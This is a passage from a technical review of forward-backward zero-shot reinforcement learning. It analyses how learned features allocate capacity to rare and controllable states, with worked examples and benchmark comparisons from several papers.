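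For the delayed part, SUAF starts with the successor measure of the data-collecting policy, counted from the next step on. It subtracts the policy's average over present actions, which leaves only the effect of the present action. The features come from the leading components of a singular value decomposition of the result. Tang and colleagues prove that these features give the smallest possible error in the advantages for a given rank, both on average over random rewards and for the worst reward of a given size. Because the constant drops out, the full decomposition needs at most one feature fewer than there are states, however many actions there are, which makes 11 on the ring.

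Ollivier's criterion covers both parts together. If rewards depend on actions, compressing both parts together can leave an error until the features cover almost every contrast between actions. If rewards depend only on the state, the immediate part is zero, and it follows from the definitions that SUAF's reward features are the best under Ollivier's criterion, provided the data follow the policy's long-run distribution.

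Tang and colleagues also computed the features exactly, without neural networks, in three small environments: an open grid, four rooms, and Taxi, in which a taxi picks up and delivers passengers. The best eight features captured 34, 18 and 4 per cent of the sum of squares in the delayed part, while eight features from the plain successor measure, as in one-step FB, captured 6, 1 and 0 per cent. In Taxi, the two sets of features had nothing in common. A good low-rank fit to M can therefore be a very poor fit to what an agent needs to choose actions.

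To learn the features, SUAF trains one network on present state-action pairs and another on later ones, making their outputs as strongly correlated as possible. The first network's outputs must average to zero over the actions in each state. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimated advantage. As in one-step FB, this is a single step of policy improvement over the data-collecting policy.

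The table shows how much of the possible improvement over that policy each method achieved, where 0 is no improvement and 1 is optimal.

| Tasks | One-step FB | SUAF | FB | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, single locations | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Four rooms, single locations | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Grid, composite state reward | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Four rooms, composite state reward | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
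| Grid, reward for actions | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Four rooms, reward for actions | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Comparing SUAF with one-step FB is the fairest test of the theory, because both methods improve the same policy once. SUAF did clearly better on three of the four sets of state rewards and equally well on the other, which supports removing what does not depend on the action. But FB and TD-JEPA, which learn a family of improved policies, did better than SUAF on most state rewards, so the benefit of improving a policy more than once can outweigh that of better features.

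Tang and colleagues stress that SUAF scored highest on tasks held out as "out-of-distribution". In the grid and the four rooms, that lead comes entirely from the rewards for actions, which SUAF's immediate part handles exactly, so it is not evidence for better features.

On simulated robots, SUAF had the highest average on held-out tasks in all four domains, but by margins well within the variation between runs. In the main comparison it led only in the large ant maze, with a success rate of 35 per cent against 34 for HILP. The baselines were also weak. On the walker, Tang and colleagues report average returns of 400 for FB and 316 for TD-JEPA, less than half of what Nakshbandi and colleagues report for the same two methods. The two evaluations may differ, but SUAF's average of 445 is also far below the figures from Nakshbandi and colleagues.

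The features that are best on average may do little for a particular reward, as the delivery task in Taxi shows. Only 4 of its 2,400 state-action pairs carry a reward. The first 64 features account for less than 1 per cent of the reward's squared effect on delayed advantages, and two-thirds of that effect lies beyond feature 256. Even with exact features, the agent barely improved when it used 280 of them and became optimal only with all 399. None of the eight methods compared made any progress on this task.

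## Does the agent favour states that its data visit often or cover well?

In the best fit to the successor measure M, a room with 1 per cent of the data can get as much of the limited rank as a room with 99 per cent. So although the features that were best on average in Taxi almost ignored the four state-action pairs that carried the delivery reward, rank does not always go to whatever fills most of the data. In practice, training still favours well-covered states, because networks learn from finite samples and cannot learn about what the data leave out.

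### The capacity share of a state

Suppose that B is normalised, so that E_ρ[B Bᵀ] is the identity. The capacity share of a state s is

c(s) = ρ(s) |B(s)|²

where |B(s)|² is the squared length of B(s). It measures how much of a reward in s alone survives projection:

1. A reward of 1 in s and 0 elsewhere has an average square of ρ(s).
2. Its task vector is ρ(s) B(s), so the projected reward in any state s' is ρ(s) B(s) · B(s').
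3. Because B is normalised, the average square of the projected reward is the squared length of the task vector, ρ(s)² |B(s)|².
4. Dividing this by ρ(s) gives ρ(s) |B(s)|².

Projection never makes a reward larger in this sense, so the share lies between 0 and 1. Setting s' = s in step 2 shows that the share also equals the projected reward's value at s. Statisticians call it leverage.

The shares add up to d, because the sum of ρ(s) |B(s)|² over all states is the sum of the diagonal entries of E_ρ[B Bᵀ]. For a fixed rank, one state's share can therefore grow only if other states' shares shrink. The capacity of a region is the sum of its states' shares.

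The agent can behave well even when each state's share is low. On the ring with the cosine and sine features, each of the twelve states has a share of 1/6, yet the agent reaches every goal optimally. The four-block features from the sparsity example give each state a share of 1/3, but leave the agent with no incentive to take the last step to its goal. The share measures how sharply the agent can represent a reward in one state, while good behaviour often requires only that the represented reward increase towards that state.

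### How the loss weights rare states

The best fit minimises the average squared gap between F · B and M/ρ, where the starting state s₀ and the destination s' are independent draws from the data. If M̂ = F · B ρ(s') is the agent's estimate of M, and actions are left out for simplicity, this loss is

Σ ρ(s₀) ρ(s') [ (M̂ − M) / ρ(s') ]² = Σ [ ρ(s₀) / ρ(s') ] (M̂ − M)²

In practice, training reduces the gap between the two sides of the consistency rule for M, and Touati and colleagues give the same weighting for this gap.

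Errors from rarely visited starting states count less in the average training loss. Touati and Ollivier show that the agent's performance loss on a given reward depends on the errors at state-action pairs one step away from the optimal paths. If those paths run through rarely visited states, the agent can do badly on that reward even though its training loss is low.

Among errors of the same size, those about rarely visited destinations count more. An error of 0.1 visits adds ten times as much to the loss for a state with 0.1 per cent of the data as for a state with 1 per cent. But policies usually visit rare states less, so the errors there tend to be smaller too. If every error is the same fraction of ρ(s'), common destinations count more instead. The formula alone therefore does not determine which states get the capacity.

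### Two rooms with a seldom-used door

The following example is a direct calculation, not from a published source. A large room has 990 states and a small room has 10. All 1,000 states are equally common in the data, so 99 per cent of the data comes from the large room and 1 per cent from the small one. At each step, the reference policy usually jumps to a random state in the current room. It moves to the other room with probability 0.0001 from the large room and 0.0099 from the small one, which keeps the long-run shares the same as in the data. The discount factor is 0.95.

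M then has only three kinds of pattern:

- The constant has an eigenvalue of 20.
- A pattern with one value per room has an eigenvalue of 16.8, because 99 per cent of it survives each step and 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.99) = 16.8. To average 0 with an average square of 1, it must be −0.10 in the large room and 9.95 in the small one.
- Any pattern that averages to zero within each room vanishes after one step, so its eigenvalue is 1.

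The best fit with d = 2 uses the constant and the room pattern.

| Room | Share of the data | B(s) | Squared length of B(s) | Capacity of the room | Capacity share of each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.99 | (1, −0.10) | 1.01 | 1 | 1/990 |
| Small | 0.01 | (1, 9.95) | 100 | 1 | 1/10 |

Each room gets exactly one unit of capacity, so a state in the small room gets 99 times the share of a state in the large room, even though both appear equally often in the data.

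This follows from the loss. An agent that starts in the small room makes 16.8 of its 20 discounted visits there, but the best fit with the constant feature alone predicts 0.2. Omitting the room pattern would add 16.8², or about 282, to the loss. Only one pair in 10,000 has both its start and its destination in the small room, but these pairs account for 98 per cent of the increase because the error on each is so large.

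Within a room, capacity does depend on visits. B is the same in all of a room's states, so each state's share of the room's capacity equals its fraction of the room's data. If the policy visited one state in the small room twice as often as another, that state would get twice as much capacity.

With these two features, a reward in one state of the small room becomes 0.1 in all of that room's ten states and 0 in the large room. A reward in one state of the large room becomes 1/990 throughout that room. In both cases, the resulting reward shows which room the agent should go to but doesn't distinguish between the states within it.

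### When the small room loses its feature

The small room keeps its unit only if no other pattern fades more slowly than the room pattern. Suppose the large room has two halves of 495 states each, the policy crosses from one half to the other with probability 0.01 per step, and the door is equally easy to reach from both. A pattern that is positive in one half, negative in the other and zero in the small room retains about 98 per cent of its size per step. The room pattern retains 99 per cent, so the small room still keeps its unit.

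If the policy uses the door ten times as often, only 90 per cent of the room pattern survives each step, and the agent's two features no longer include it. The large room then has a capacity of 1.99 and the small room 0.01. This happens once the policy leaves the small room more than once in 50 steps on average. A third feature would restore the small room's one unit of capacity.

The best fit therefore favours regions that the policy is slow to leave, and a region's share of the data matters much less. If half the data came from the small room while the policy still used the door often, the small room's capacity would rise only from 0.01 to 0.03.

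All of this assumes one fixed policy. FB also has to fit policies that go to the small room and stay there. Under those policies the agent is slow to leave, however convenient the door is, so fitting them could help FB keep a feature for that room.

### Why a trained network may favour common states

The room pattern's value in the small room is 9.95 if that room has 1 per cent of the data, 32 if it has 0.1 per cent and 100 if it has 0.01 per cent. A training batch of 1,024 states, the size that Touati and colleagues used, contains on average about 10, 1 and 0.1 states from the small room in these three cases. As the room's share of the data shrinks, the network therefore has to learn a larger value from fewer examples.

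Their implementation makes such a spike even harder to produce, because it scales every B(s) to length √d. If B is also exactly normalised, each state's capacity share is d ρ(s), so capacity is proportional to visits. With d = 2, the large room would get 1.98 units and the small room 0.02. With d = 50, the small room would get 0.5. Touati and colleagues do not discuss this result, which follows from combining the two conditions.

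Training enforces normalisation only through a penalty, so the trained features may be only partly normalised. B could still point in one direction in the large room and in a perpendicular direction in the small one. The span would be the same as in the best fit, but the average squares of the two features would be 1.98 and 0.02 instead of 1 and 1, which the penalty discourages. The benchmark scores do not show how far the penalty prevents this in a trained agent, so that would have to be measured separately.

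### States missing from the data

If none of the data comes from the small room, the room gets no capacity. The loss evaluates B only at states in the data, so only the network's tendency to give similar outputs for similar inputs constrains B elsewhere. The task vector E_ρ[r B] also gives unseen states no weight, so a reward that is nonzero only at those states produces a task vector of zero.

A user can still set z = B(g) for a goal g that is absent from the data, but whether this works depends on how well the network extrapolates. Touati and Ollivier note that their optimality theorem makes sense only if ρ covers every reachable part of the environment. If a policy visits a state where ρ is zero, F · B ρ cannot equal M there, so an exact factorisation may not exist.

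More features do not help with states missing from the dataset, because they add capacity only where there are data. More reward labels from the same dataset cannot help either.

### Estimating the reward from a few samples

Even if B represents a region well, the task vector can miss a reward there when the user specifies the reward through samples. If 100 labelled states are drawn from the training distribution, the probability that none comes from the small room, which holds 1 per cent of the data, is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. A reward in that room then has no effect on the task vector. The 10,000 labels of the 2023 benchmark would practically never miss the room, but they would miss a region with 0.01 per cent of the data with the same probability of 0.37.

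When the sample includes a rare region, the agent can overestimate that region's reward. Suppose the reward is 1 in every state of the large room and 0.5 in every state of the small room. With the two features from the best fit, the average of r B over 100 samples gives the small room an estimated reward of 0.5 times the number of samples that fall in it. With probability 0.26, two or more samples fall in the small room, and the agent then wrongly prefers it. The estimate is right on average, but it is much noisier for rare states.

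Touati and Ollivier's bound on the loss from this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. It grows with d and with the largest ratio of peak to root-mean-square size that any weighted sum of the features can have. When B is normalised, this largest ratio equals the greatest length of any B(s). It is 10 in the two rooms and 1.41 on the ring with two features. A representation that gives rare states their own feature therefore tends to need more reward labels.

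The user could instead sample 50 labels from each room, so that neither is missed. But the simple average of r B is correct only for samples from the training distribution. With these samples, it would in effect change the large room's reward from 1 to 0.51 and the small room's from 0.5 to 25.

The regression that Touati and Ollivier propose for labels from a different distribution avoids this. It recovers the true rewards from just one label in each room, because every reward with one value per room lies in the span. If all the labels come from one room, the regression has no unique solution, because B takes only one value there.

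If the training data are still available, the user can also fit any reward model, including a nonlinear one, to the new labels and average its predictions times B over the training data. However, the model's predictions for a room without labels are guesses.

For a reward outside the span, regression finds the closest reward in the span under the new distribution instead of ρ. The user can therefore choose where the fit should be good without retraining the agent, but cannot add a feature that B lacks. When the door is used frequently, the two features are the constant and the contrast between the halves. Regression then fits a constant to a reward of 1 throughout the small room, however many labels come from that room, as long as the other labels are split evenly between the halves.

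### How much the dataset mattered in the 2023 benchmark

Touati and colleagues used data from three exploration algorithms. RND explores states that are new to the agent, APS rewards a diverse set of behaviours, and Proto explores using learned prototype states. They trained each source of features separately on each dataset, except APS, which can learn features only from its own data. The table gives scores averaged over the four tasks for each robot and over 20 goals for the maze.

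| Environment | FB, RND data | FB, APS data | FB, Proto data | Laplacian, RND data | Laplacian, APS data | Laplacian, Proto data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 654 | 600 | 666 | 613 | 506 | 662 |
| Cheetah | 513 | 583 | 504 | 242 | 564 | 452 |
| Four-legged robot | 606 | 690 | 222 | 505 | 674 | 167 |
| Maze | 710 | 410 | 326 | 707 | 432 | 571 |

FB's score on the four-legged robot fell by about two-thirds when the data came from Proto instead of APS or RND. TD3, which does not have to compress the reward into d numbers, also did poorly on the Proto data, so the data must be the main problem there.

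In the maze, however, FB scored much lower than Laplacian features on the Proto data, although the two were level on the RND data. Features from contrastive learning varied even more, scoring 736 on the RND data but 12 and 19 on the other two datasets. So the same data can be good enough for one way of learning features but not for another.

The headline percentages hide part of this effect because they divide each score by TD3's score on the same data. A method can therefore get a high percentage on a poor dataset while performing badly. Touati and colleagues point out that this inflated the transition model's score on the Proto data. They did not report results by how common the rewarded states were, so the benchmark shows that coverage matters but does not test how B allocates its capacity.

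### Actions missing from the data

The data may cover a state well but contain only some of the actions possible there. The FB loss uses a prediction for the next state and the action that π_z takes in it. π_z picks the action with the highest score, and if the data do not include that action, no observed transition corrects an error in its score.

Picking the action with the highest estimated value turns random errors into an upward bias. If ten actions are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 1.54 on average. The loss then passes this error back to earlier states. An agent trained this way may seek out poorly covered actions because their estimated values are high.

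*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2024) introduces conservative versions of FB, which add a penalty adapted from ordinary reinforcement learning. The penalty lowers estimates for actions outside the data and raises them for actions in the data. VCFB applies it to the predicted values F · z, and MCFB applies it to the predicted successor measure F · B.

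*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) examined trained agents' estimates of M/ρ on two Walker tasks with RND data. Both FB and MCFB produced very large values, many of them negative, although a count of visits cannot be negative. The paper attributes these errors to unseen actions and networks that are not expressive enough.

The negative values alone are weak evidence for this, because even the best fit of limited rank can contain them. For an agent that stands on its goal, the best two-feature fit on the ring is 40 at the goal and −40 on the opposite side. The size of the values is stronger evidence, since the loss should keep them near the true scale.

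Their own method, BREEZE, avoids scoring unseen actions in the part of the loss that trains F · z as a Q-function. It replaces the score of the policy's next action with an estimate of the best score among actions in the data. When learning this estimate, it weights underestimates 99 times as heavily as overestimates. The policy learns by advantage weighting, which Cetin and colleagues also used. BREEZE also makes two larger changes unrelated to coverage. It uses attention-based networks for F and B, and its policy is a diffusion model that generates several candidate actions and keeps the one with the highest score.

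Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets for each of Walker, the Jaco arm and the four-legged robot. They then repeated the test with 100,000 transitions drawn at random from each dataset. Each region's expected share of the data stays the same in such a subset, but coverage is thinner. A region that holds one in every 100,000 transitions has a 37% chance of being missing from the subset. The table shows their reported scores, averaged over the four datasets.

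| Robot and data | FB | VCFB | MCFB | BREEZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, full data | 542 | 505 | 527 | 614 |
| Walker, 100,000 transitions | 313 | 372 | 334 | 487 |
| Jaco, full data | 24 | 26 | 25 | 92 |
| Jaco, 100,000 transitions | 15 | 15 | 19 | 31 |
| Four-legged, full data | 531 | 492 | 551 | 620 |
| Four-legged, 100,000 transitions | 252 | 245 | 242 | 414 |

FB lost 42 per cent of its score on Walker and 52 per cent on the four-legged robot when the data became thin. The conservative penalties helped only in some cases. With thin data, VCFB scored 19 per cent higher than FB on Walker but slightly lower on the four-legged robot. BREEZE scored highest in every row and lost a smaller share of its score on both walking robots, but it lost two-thirds of its score on Jaco. HILP, which was not included in the thin-data test, matched BREEZE on Walker with full data.

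These scores are optimistic because, for every method, the researchers reported scores from the point in training with the best average performance on the test tasks. Someone who deploys a zero-shot agent doesn't have those tasks to choose that point with.

It is also unclear how much of BREEZE's gain comes from avoiding unseen actions. With a simple Gaussian policy instead of the diffusion model, BREEZE scored 530 on the four-legged robot with RND data, below the 671 of standard FB. This version did better than FB on Walker and Jaco. Avoiding unseen actions therefore does not explain the results on all three robots, and the more expressive policy matters a great deal.

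### Collecting more balanced data

Unlike a method that learns from a fixed dataset, an agent that collects its own data can fill gaps in that data, but it can also make them worse. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues, 2026) describes training FB on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, without any outside data. The robot explored by following policies for random task vectors. The variety of its data stopped growing, its performance on test tasks got worse, and it dragged its feet along the ground.

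Adding a penalty on unnatural movement stopped the dragging but narrowed the data further. Hu and colleagues suspect that the penalty favoured standing still. In this setting, an agent that knows few behaviours also collects data from few behaviours, so poor coverage leads to more poor coverage.

Their method, FB-MEBE, sends the robot towards states that are rare in its data. It estimates the density q(s) of past states, draws a goal state from the stored data with a weight of q(s)^(−β), and follows the policy for z = B(s). Suppose one state appears a tenth as often as another in the data. With β = 0, the robot chooses the rarer state as a goal a tenth as often. With β = 1, it chooses both equally often, and with β = 2, the value in the main tests, it chooses the rarer state ten times as often. The method picks 80 per cent of its exploration tasks this way and the rest at random.

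On 17 tasks in which the robot had to move at a given velocity, FB-MEBE had the highest average return of the four versions of FB compared, each trained five times. The gain was largest at high speeds, which were rare in standard FB's data. On tasks with a target body orientation, FB-MEBE did about as well on average as the version with β = 0. It did better than that version at large angles but worse at small ones, where even the version that explored at random with the movement penalty did better than FB-MEBE.

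The comparison somewhat favours FB-MEBE, because it measured density only on variables that the tests would use (horizontal velocity for the velocity tasks and the direction of gravity relative to the body for the orientation tasks). Rarity is also a poor guide to usefulness. For the velocity tasks, Hu and colleagues had to exclude states in which the robot tilted by more than 21.5 degrees, because a falling robot reaches high speeds that have nothing to do with walking.

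Hu and colleagues suggest that FB-MEBE did worse at small angles because it allocated more capacity to extreme orientations. The two-room calculation shows that a change in the data need not change the allocation, since the small room can have one unit of capacity whether it supplies 1 per cent of the data or half. The robot may instead have had fewer examples of small angles to learn from. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the capacity shares of small and large angles before and after the change in exploration. Hu and colleagues did not measure B in this way, and they leave open whether FB favours some behaviours over others.

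## Does the agent favour states it can control?

A falling robot passes through states that are rare in its data, but its actions have little effect on which states those are. The FB loss fits F · B to the successor measures of policies and has no term for control, so any preference for controllable states has to come from those policies.

### Two meanings of "controllable"

"Controllable" can mean that some policy takes the agent to a state, or that the agent's actions change a variable. On the ring, position is controllable in both senses. If we add weather, which is either sunny or rainy and flips with probability 0.01 at each step whatever the agent does, there are 24 joint states. An agent that starts in the rain makes 2.75 discounted visits to sunny states, and one that starts in sunshine makes 17.25. Weather is controllable only in the first sense, because the agent reaches sunny states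 but no policy changes either number.

For states the agent cannot reach, the features that help fit M are mostly the same ones that help choose actions. Suppose each episode begins in an entry state beside the ring that the agent can never return to. A reward there adds value only in the entry state, so ignoring it barely worsens the fit, and no action could collect that reward again.

The two aims differ for variables that the agent observes but cannot influence. M includes visits to sunny states whether or not the agent caused them, so F · B fits M better if it predicts the weather. But the weather adds the same amount to the score of every action, so predicting it doesn't help the agent choose between them.

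### A ring with weather

The following figures are direct calculations, not from a published source. The reference policy is again the random walker that stays put half the time, and the data contain all 24 states equally often. The weather pattern is +1 in sunshine and −1 in rain. Its expected value after one step is 0.98 times its current value, so its eigenvalue in M is 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.98) = 14.5.

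For patterns with an average square of 1, "Size in M" is the root mean square of the values they produce, and the last column is Ollivier's average squared advantage.

| Pattern | Number of patterns | Size in M, random walker | Size in M, twelve goal policies | Advantage score, random walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| weather | 1 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 0 |
| position, one peak | 2 | 8.80 | 18.0 | 9.05 |
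| position, one peak, times weather | 2 | 7.61 | 12.7 | 6.50 |
| position, two peaks | 2 | 3.48 | 16.9 | 4.78 |

For the random walker, the best rank-2 fit keeps the constant and the weather. Every projected reward depends only on the weather, so the agent has no reason to prefer any action, whatever reward the user specifies. Leaving out the weather would add 210 to the average squared error, compared with 77 for leaving out either of the first two position patterns. The fit keeps the weather ahead of these patterns as long as the weather flips less than about once every 30 steps.

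One weather variable takes up only one feature, and at rank 4 the agent can again reach every position. Several such variables take up far more, because their combinations also change slowly. Suppose seven lamps beside the ring each flip independently with probability 0.01. The product of two lamp patterns keeps 96 per cent of its size per step and the product of three keeps 94 per cent, while the position pattern with one peak keeps 93 per cent. The constant, the 7 single lamps, the 21 pairs and the 35 triples therefore take up the first 64 features, ahead of position. An agent with 50 features, as many as the robots in the 2023 benchmark had, would represent nothing about position if it fitted only the random walker.

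Uncontrollable features can also magnify the effect of small errors in F. If the rank-4 agent's goal is state 0 in sunshine, the weather contributes +14.5 or −14.5 to every action's score. In state 1, the scores for taking the last step and for waiting differ by only 0.25, so the choice can reverse if errors in F make the weather's contribution differ by 2 per cent between the two actions.

### Sharing B across many policies

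FB has to fit many policies at once, which can reverse the order. With the best shared B, found as before, for the twelve policies that each walk to one position and stay there, the one-peak position patterns have a size of 18.0 and all the other position patterns are close to 17. No policy affects the weather, so it stays at 14.5 and falls from second place to thirteenth. The seven lamps would also come after all eleven position patterns.

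The reason is that the agent can hold its position still for as long as the policy requires, and goal-directed policies commonly do this. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) describes a zero-shot policy as one that might go to the maximum of its estimated reward and stay there if possible. A loss that only trains the agent to predict visits can therefore produce a preference for controllable variables.

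The agent's preference for states it can control has limits. Weather that flips less often than about once every 350 steps has a size above 18.0 and ranks above position even under the twelve goal policies. A floor colour that changes only between episodes has the full size of 20 under any policy.

The policies must also be goal-directed. If B contains only the constant and the weather, every action gets the same score for every z. An agent that breaks ties at random then wanders round the ring, and the best rank-2 fit to that wandering is again the constant and the weather. At rank 3, the constant, cosine and sine can persist instead, because the agent walks to goals under their policies and the best fit to those policies keeps the same three features. The calculation doesn't determine which kind of solution training would reach in a larger environment.

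*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* also points out that FB features need not be optimal when the designer knows what kinds of task to expect. For example, a designer who knows that no task will concern the weather can leave it out of B's input.

### Selecting for effects on actions

Features chosen by advantage leave out the weather at any flip rate, since a reward based on weather alone gives no action an advantage. Tang and colleagues connect this to conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the present action helps predict the future once the present state is known. When the future depends only weakly on the action, the squared singular values in their method, SUAF, add up to about twice this quantity. Knowing the action doesn't help predict future weather, so the weather alone adds nothing to the sum.

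The criterion still keeps some combinations that include the weather. Suppose the reward favours state 0 in sunshine and state 6 in rain. The agent cannot change the weather, but its best action depends on the weather. The patterns that match this reward multiply position by weather, and they score 6.50, higher than the two-peak position patterns. An agent that removed every uncontrollable variable from its features could not represent this reward.

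Two recent methods more directly separate variables by whether the agent can control them, though neither is an FB agent. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) learns independently controllable variables from how actions change its predictions of the next state. On image versions of Taxi and two grid worlds, it recovered variables that matched those an expert would choose. *CF-JEPA* (2026) learns a model of the environment with one part that actions can control and another that evolves on its own. It treats anything no action can change as a distractor. According to the paper, this works for irrelevant background movement but not for things that interfere with the task, such as an object blocking the view.

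A smaller change is to keep the FB loss and add the action-independent term from Touati and Ollivier's general theorem. That term could represent the whole weather forecast without using any of the d features.

### Inverse dynamics and diversity

Two of the feature sources in the 2023 benchmark are also meant to favour what the agent can control. Touati and colleagues describe the inverse model, which predicts the action taken between two states, as a way to extract the controllable aspects of the environment. The weather on the ring does not help predict the action, so including it in the features does not lower the loss.

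But features trained with the loss may also leave out most of what the agent needs. On the ring, the remainder when the position is divided by 3, before and after a move, is enough to tell left, stay and right apart. The cosine and sine with four peaks provide exactly that. These two features have the same values in states 0, 3, 6 and 9, so with them alone, a reward in state 0 becomes a wave with peaks in all four states. The agent walks to the nearest peak and reaches its goal from only 3 of the 12 states.

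APS, the diversity method, instead looks for features that distinguish the agent's policies from one another. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *APS*, maximise the mutual information between the task vector z and the visited states:

I(s; z) = H(s) − H(s|z)

H(s) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the visited states, and H(s|z) is their entropy once z is known. Knowing z doesn't make the weather any more predictable, so the weather adds the same amount to both terms and cancels out.

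In practice, APS estimates H(s) from the distances between states in a learned representation. It trains the features φ by increasing φ(s) · z for the states that policy z visits, with both vectors scaled to length 1. The vector φ(s) then points towards the average task vector of the policies that visit s. Sunny and rainy versions of the same position get the same features if each policy visits both equally often.

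The table gives the benchmark scores of both methods and FB for each task and exploration dataset. The last column uses APS data only.

| Task | Inverse, RND | Inverse, APS | Inverse, Proto | FB, RND | FB, APS | FB, Proto | APS features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, 20 goals | 4 | 8 | 7 | 710 | 410 | 326 | 59 |
| Cheetah, run | 96 | 432 | 333 | 247 | 267 | 210 | 25 |
| Cheetah, run backward | 160 | 404 | 329 | 185 | 238 | 157 | 98 |
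| Cheetah, walk | 401 | 928 | 961 | 827 | 844 | 908 | 144 |
| Cheetah, walk backward | 743 | 986 | 987 | 793 | 981 | 742 | 452 |
| Walker, flip | 461 | 452 | 510 | 578 | 413 | 507 | 39 |
| Walker, run | 251 | 290 | 259 | 388 | 346 | 336 | 35 |
| Walker, stand | 813 | 925 | 910 | 890 | 822 | 902 | 176 |
| Walker, walk | 518 | 724 | 839 | 760 | 817 | 917 | 34 |
| Four-legged, jump | 176 | 164 | 137 | 651 | 649 | 183 | 311 |
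| Four-legged, run | 98 | 91 | 88 | 429 | 476 | 137 | 196 |
| Four-legged, stand | 426 | 248 | 220 | 815 | 924 | 287 | 417 |
| Four-legged, walk | 90 | 108 | 122 | 528 | 712 | 280 | 205 |

The inverse model had the highest average score of all methods on all four Cheetah tasks with the APS and Proto data, but it scored below FB on all four with the RND data. In the maze, it almost never reached a goal. On the four-legged robot, it scored below an untrained random network in all twelve combinations of task and dataset.

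Touati and colleagues also measured how many feature dimensions varied noticeably across the RND data. The inverse model used 33 per cent of its dimensions in the maze and 30 per cent on the four-legged robot, while FB used all of its dimensions in both. The low share may explain the inverse model's failure in the maze, but it is a weaker explanation for the result on the robot, where the transition model used only 15 per cent of its dimensions and was still among the best methods on the same data.

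APS features did worse than FB on all 13 tasks with the same data, and worse than the random network on every task except the maze. The APS policies still collected useful data, since other methods trained on it did about as well on average as on RND data. A diverse set of behaviours can therefore produce good training data without good features for new rewards.

The benchmark contained no distractors, so it cannot show whether a control bias protects an agent from them. All its environments were deterministic, as Touati and colleagues point out, and their states described only the robot or the moving point in the maze. The inverse model's poor results on the benchmark do show that a control bias is not enough to produce good features.

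### Experiments with distractors

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that adds uncontrollable variables to the environment of an FB or successor-feature agent, and no measurement of which variables a trained B separates. The closest evidence comes from agents that learn from images. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that FB and HILP do much worse with images than with direct state measurements. Maps of the image regions that most affected the networks highlighted areas irrelevant to the robot's movement.

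Their remedy is to train the image encoder separately from the successor features. The encoder learns to predict the next state's representation and to infer the action taken between two images. It repeats both tasks on a version of the image that keeps only the pixels with the greatest effect on the predicted value.

To locate the fault, Sun and colleagues compared three versions of HILP on making Walker stand: with state measurements, with images, and with images and the new encoder. In all three, the estimated rewards rose with the return of a recorded path, but the value estimates tracked the return closely only with state measurements or the new encoder. The fault in the plain image version was therefore mainly in predicting the future, not in the features that represent the reward.

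This result does not carry over directly to B, because HILP does not learn its reward features by fitting successor measures. Also, an irrelevant patch of background, unlike the weather, is not necessarily an uncontrollable variable with lasting effects on M. Their full method also changes the policy network, so its overall benchmark gains do not isolate the encoder's contribution.

For agents trained only to reach goals, a theorem offers some protection against irrelevant detail. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by its temporal distance from every other state (in a deterministic environment, the length of the shortest path). It proves that two observations of the same underlying state get the same description, even if they contain different noise. The theorem assumes that the noise depends only on the current underlying state. Persistent weather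 has its own dynamics and would normally count as part of that state, so the theorem does not cover it.

Better distance features may not improve behaviour much either. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) replaced the learned distances with exact ones and found no statistically distinguishable difference in six of nine evaluations.

The Distracting Control Suite, which *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) uses, already provides suitable test environments. It adds natural videos behind a simulated robot, changes the robot's colour, or shifts the camera during an episode. The background videos are closest to the weather example because they change over time whatever the robot does.

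### A measurement that would decide it

We can't tell from each state's capacity share whether B favours control. On the ring with weather, the constant and the weather give each of the 24 joint states a share of 1/12. The constant and the alternating position pattern would give the same shares, although only the second pair represents anything about position.

A direct test would measure how much of each variable survives projection. For a variable u with an average of 0 and an average square of 1 over the data, and a normalised B, the surviving fraction is

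|E_ρ[u B]|²

The fraction is 1 if u lies in the span of the features and 0 if every feature is uncorrelated with u. If B is not normalised, regressing u on the features gives the same fraction.

On the 24-state ring with d = 3, one-step FB should keep the weather completely, because it fits only the random walker whose data it is trained on. Standard FB should drop the weather and keep the single wave if its policies have learned to walk to goals. If standard FB also keeps the weather, sharing B has not produced the expected preference for control.

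A larger experiment should separate control from persistence, since FB may keep a controllable variable only because it changes slowly. The environment could contain two lamps, one that the agent can switch and one that replays the first lamp's recorded switches from another episode, so that both change equally often in the data. One-step FB should keep about the same fraction of each. If standard FB keeps more of the switchable lamp across repeated training runs, the difference must come from control. To measure how much uncontrollable variables reduce performance, the experiment could add more replayed lamps at a fixed d and test the agent on tasks that depend only on position.

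## Which rewards does the agent practise on, and how does that tilt it?

Whether FB favours controllable variables depends on the policies it trains, which depend on the task vectors it practises with. Each training step draws random task vectors z, and F and the policy network are trained only on those vectors. For any other z, the agent relies on the networks to generalise. B does not take z as an input, but it is trained to fit the successor measures of the policies that the sampled vectors produce.

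Each z corresponds to a practice reward, so a rule for sampling z is also a prior over rewards, even if it wasn't chosen as one. By the projection result, π_z should be optimal for the reward B(s) · C⁻¹z, where C is again E_ρ[B Bᵀ]. If B is normalised, this reward is B(s) · z. Touati and colleagues added a loss that trains F(s, a, z) · z directly as the Q-function for this reward, but it made only a modest difference.

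### Random directions and random goals

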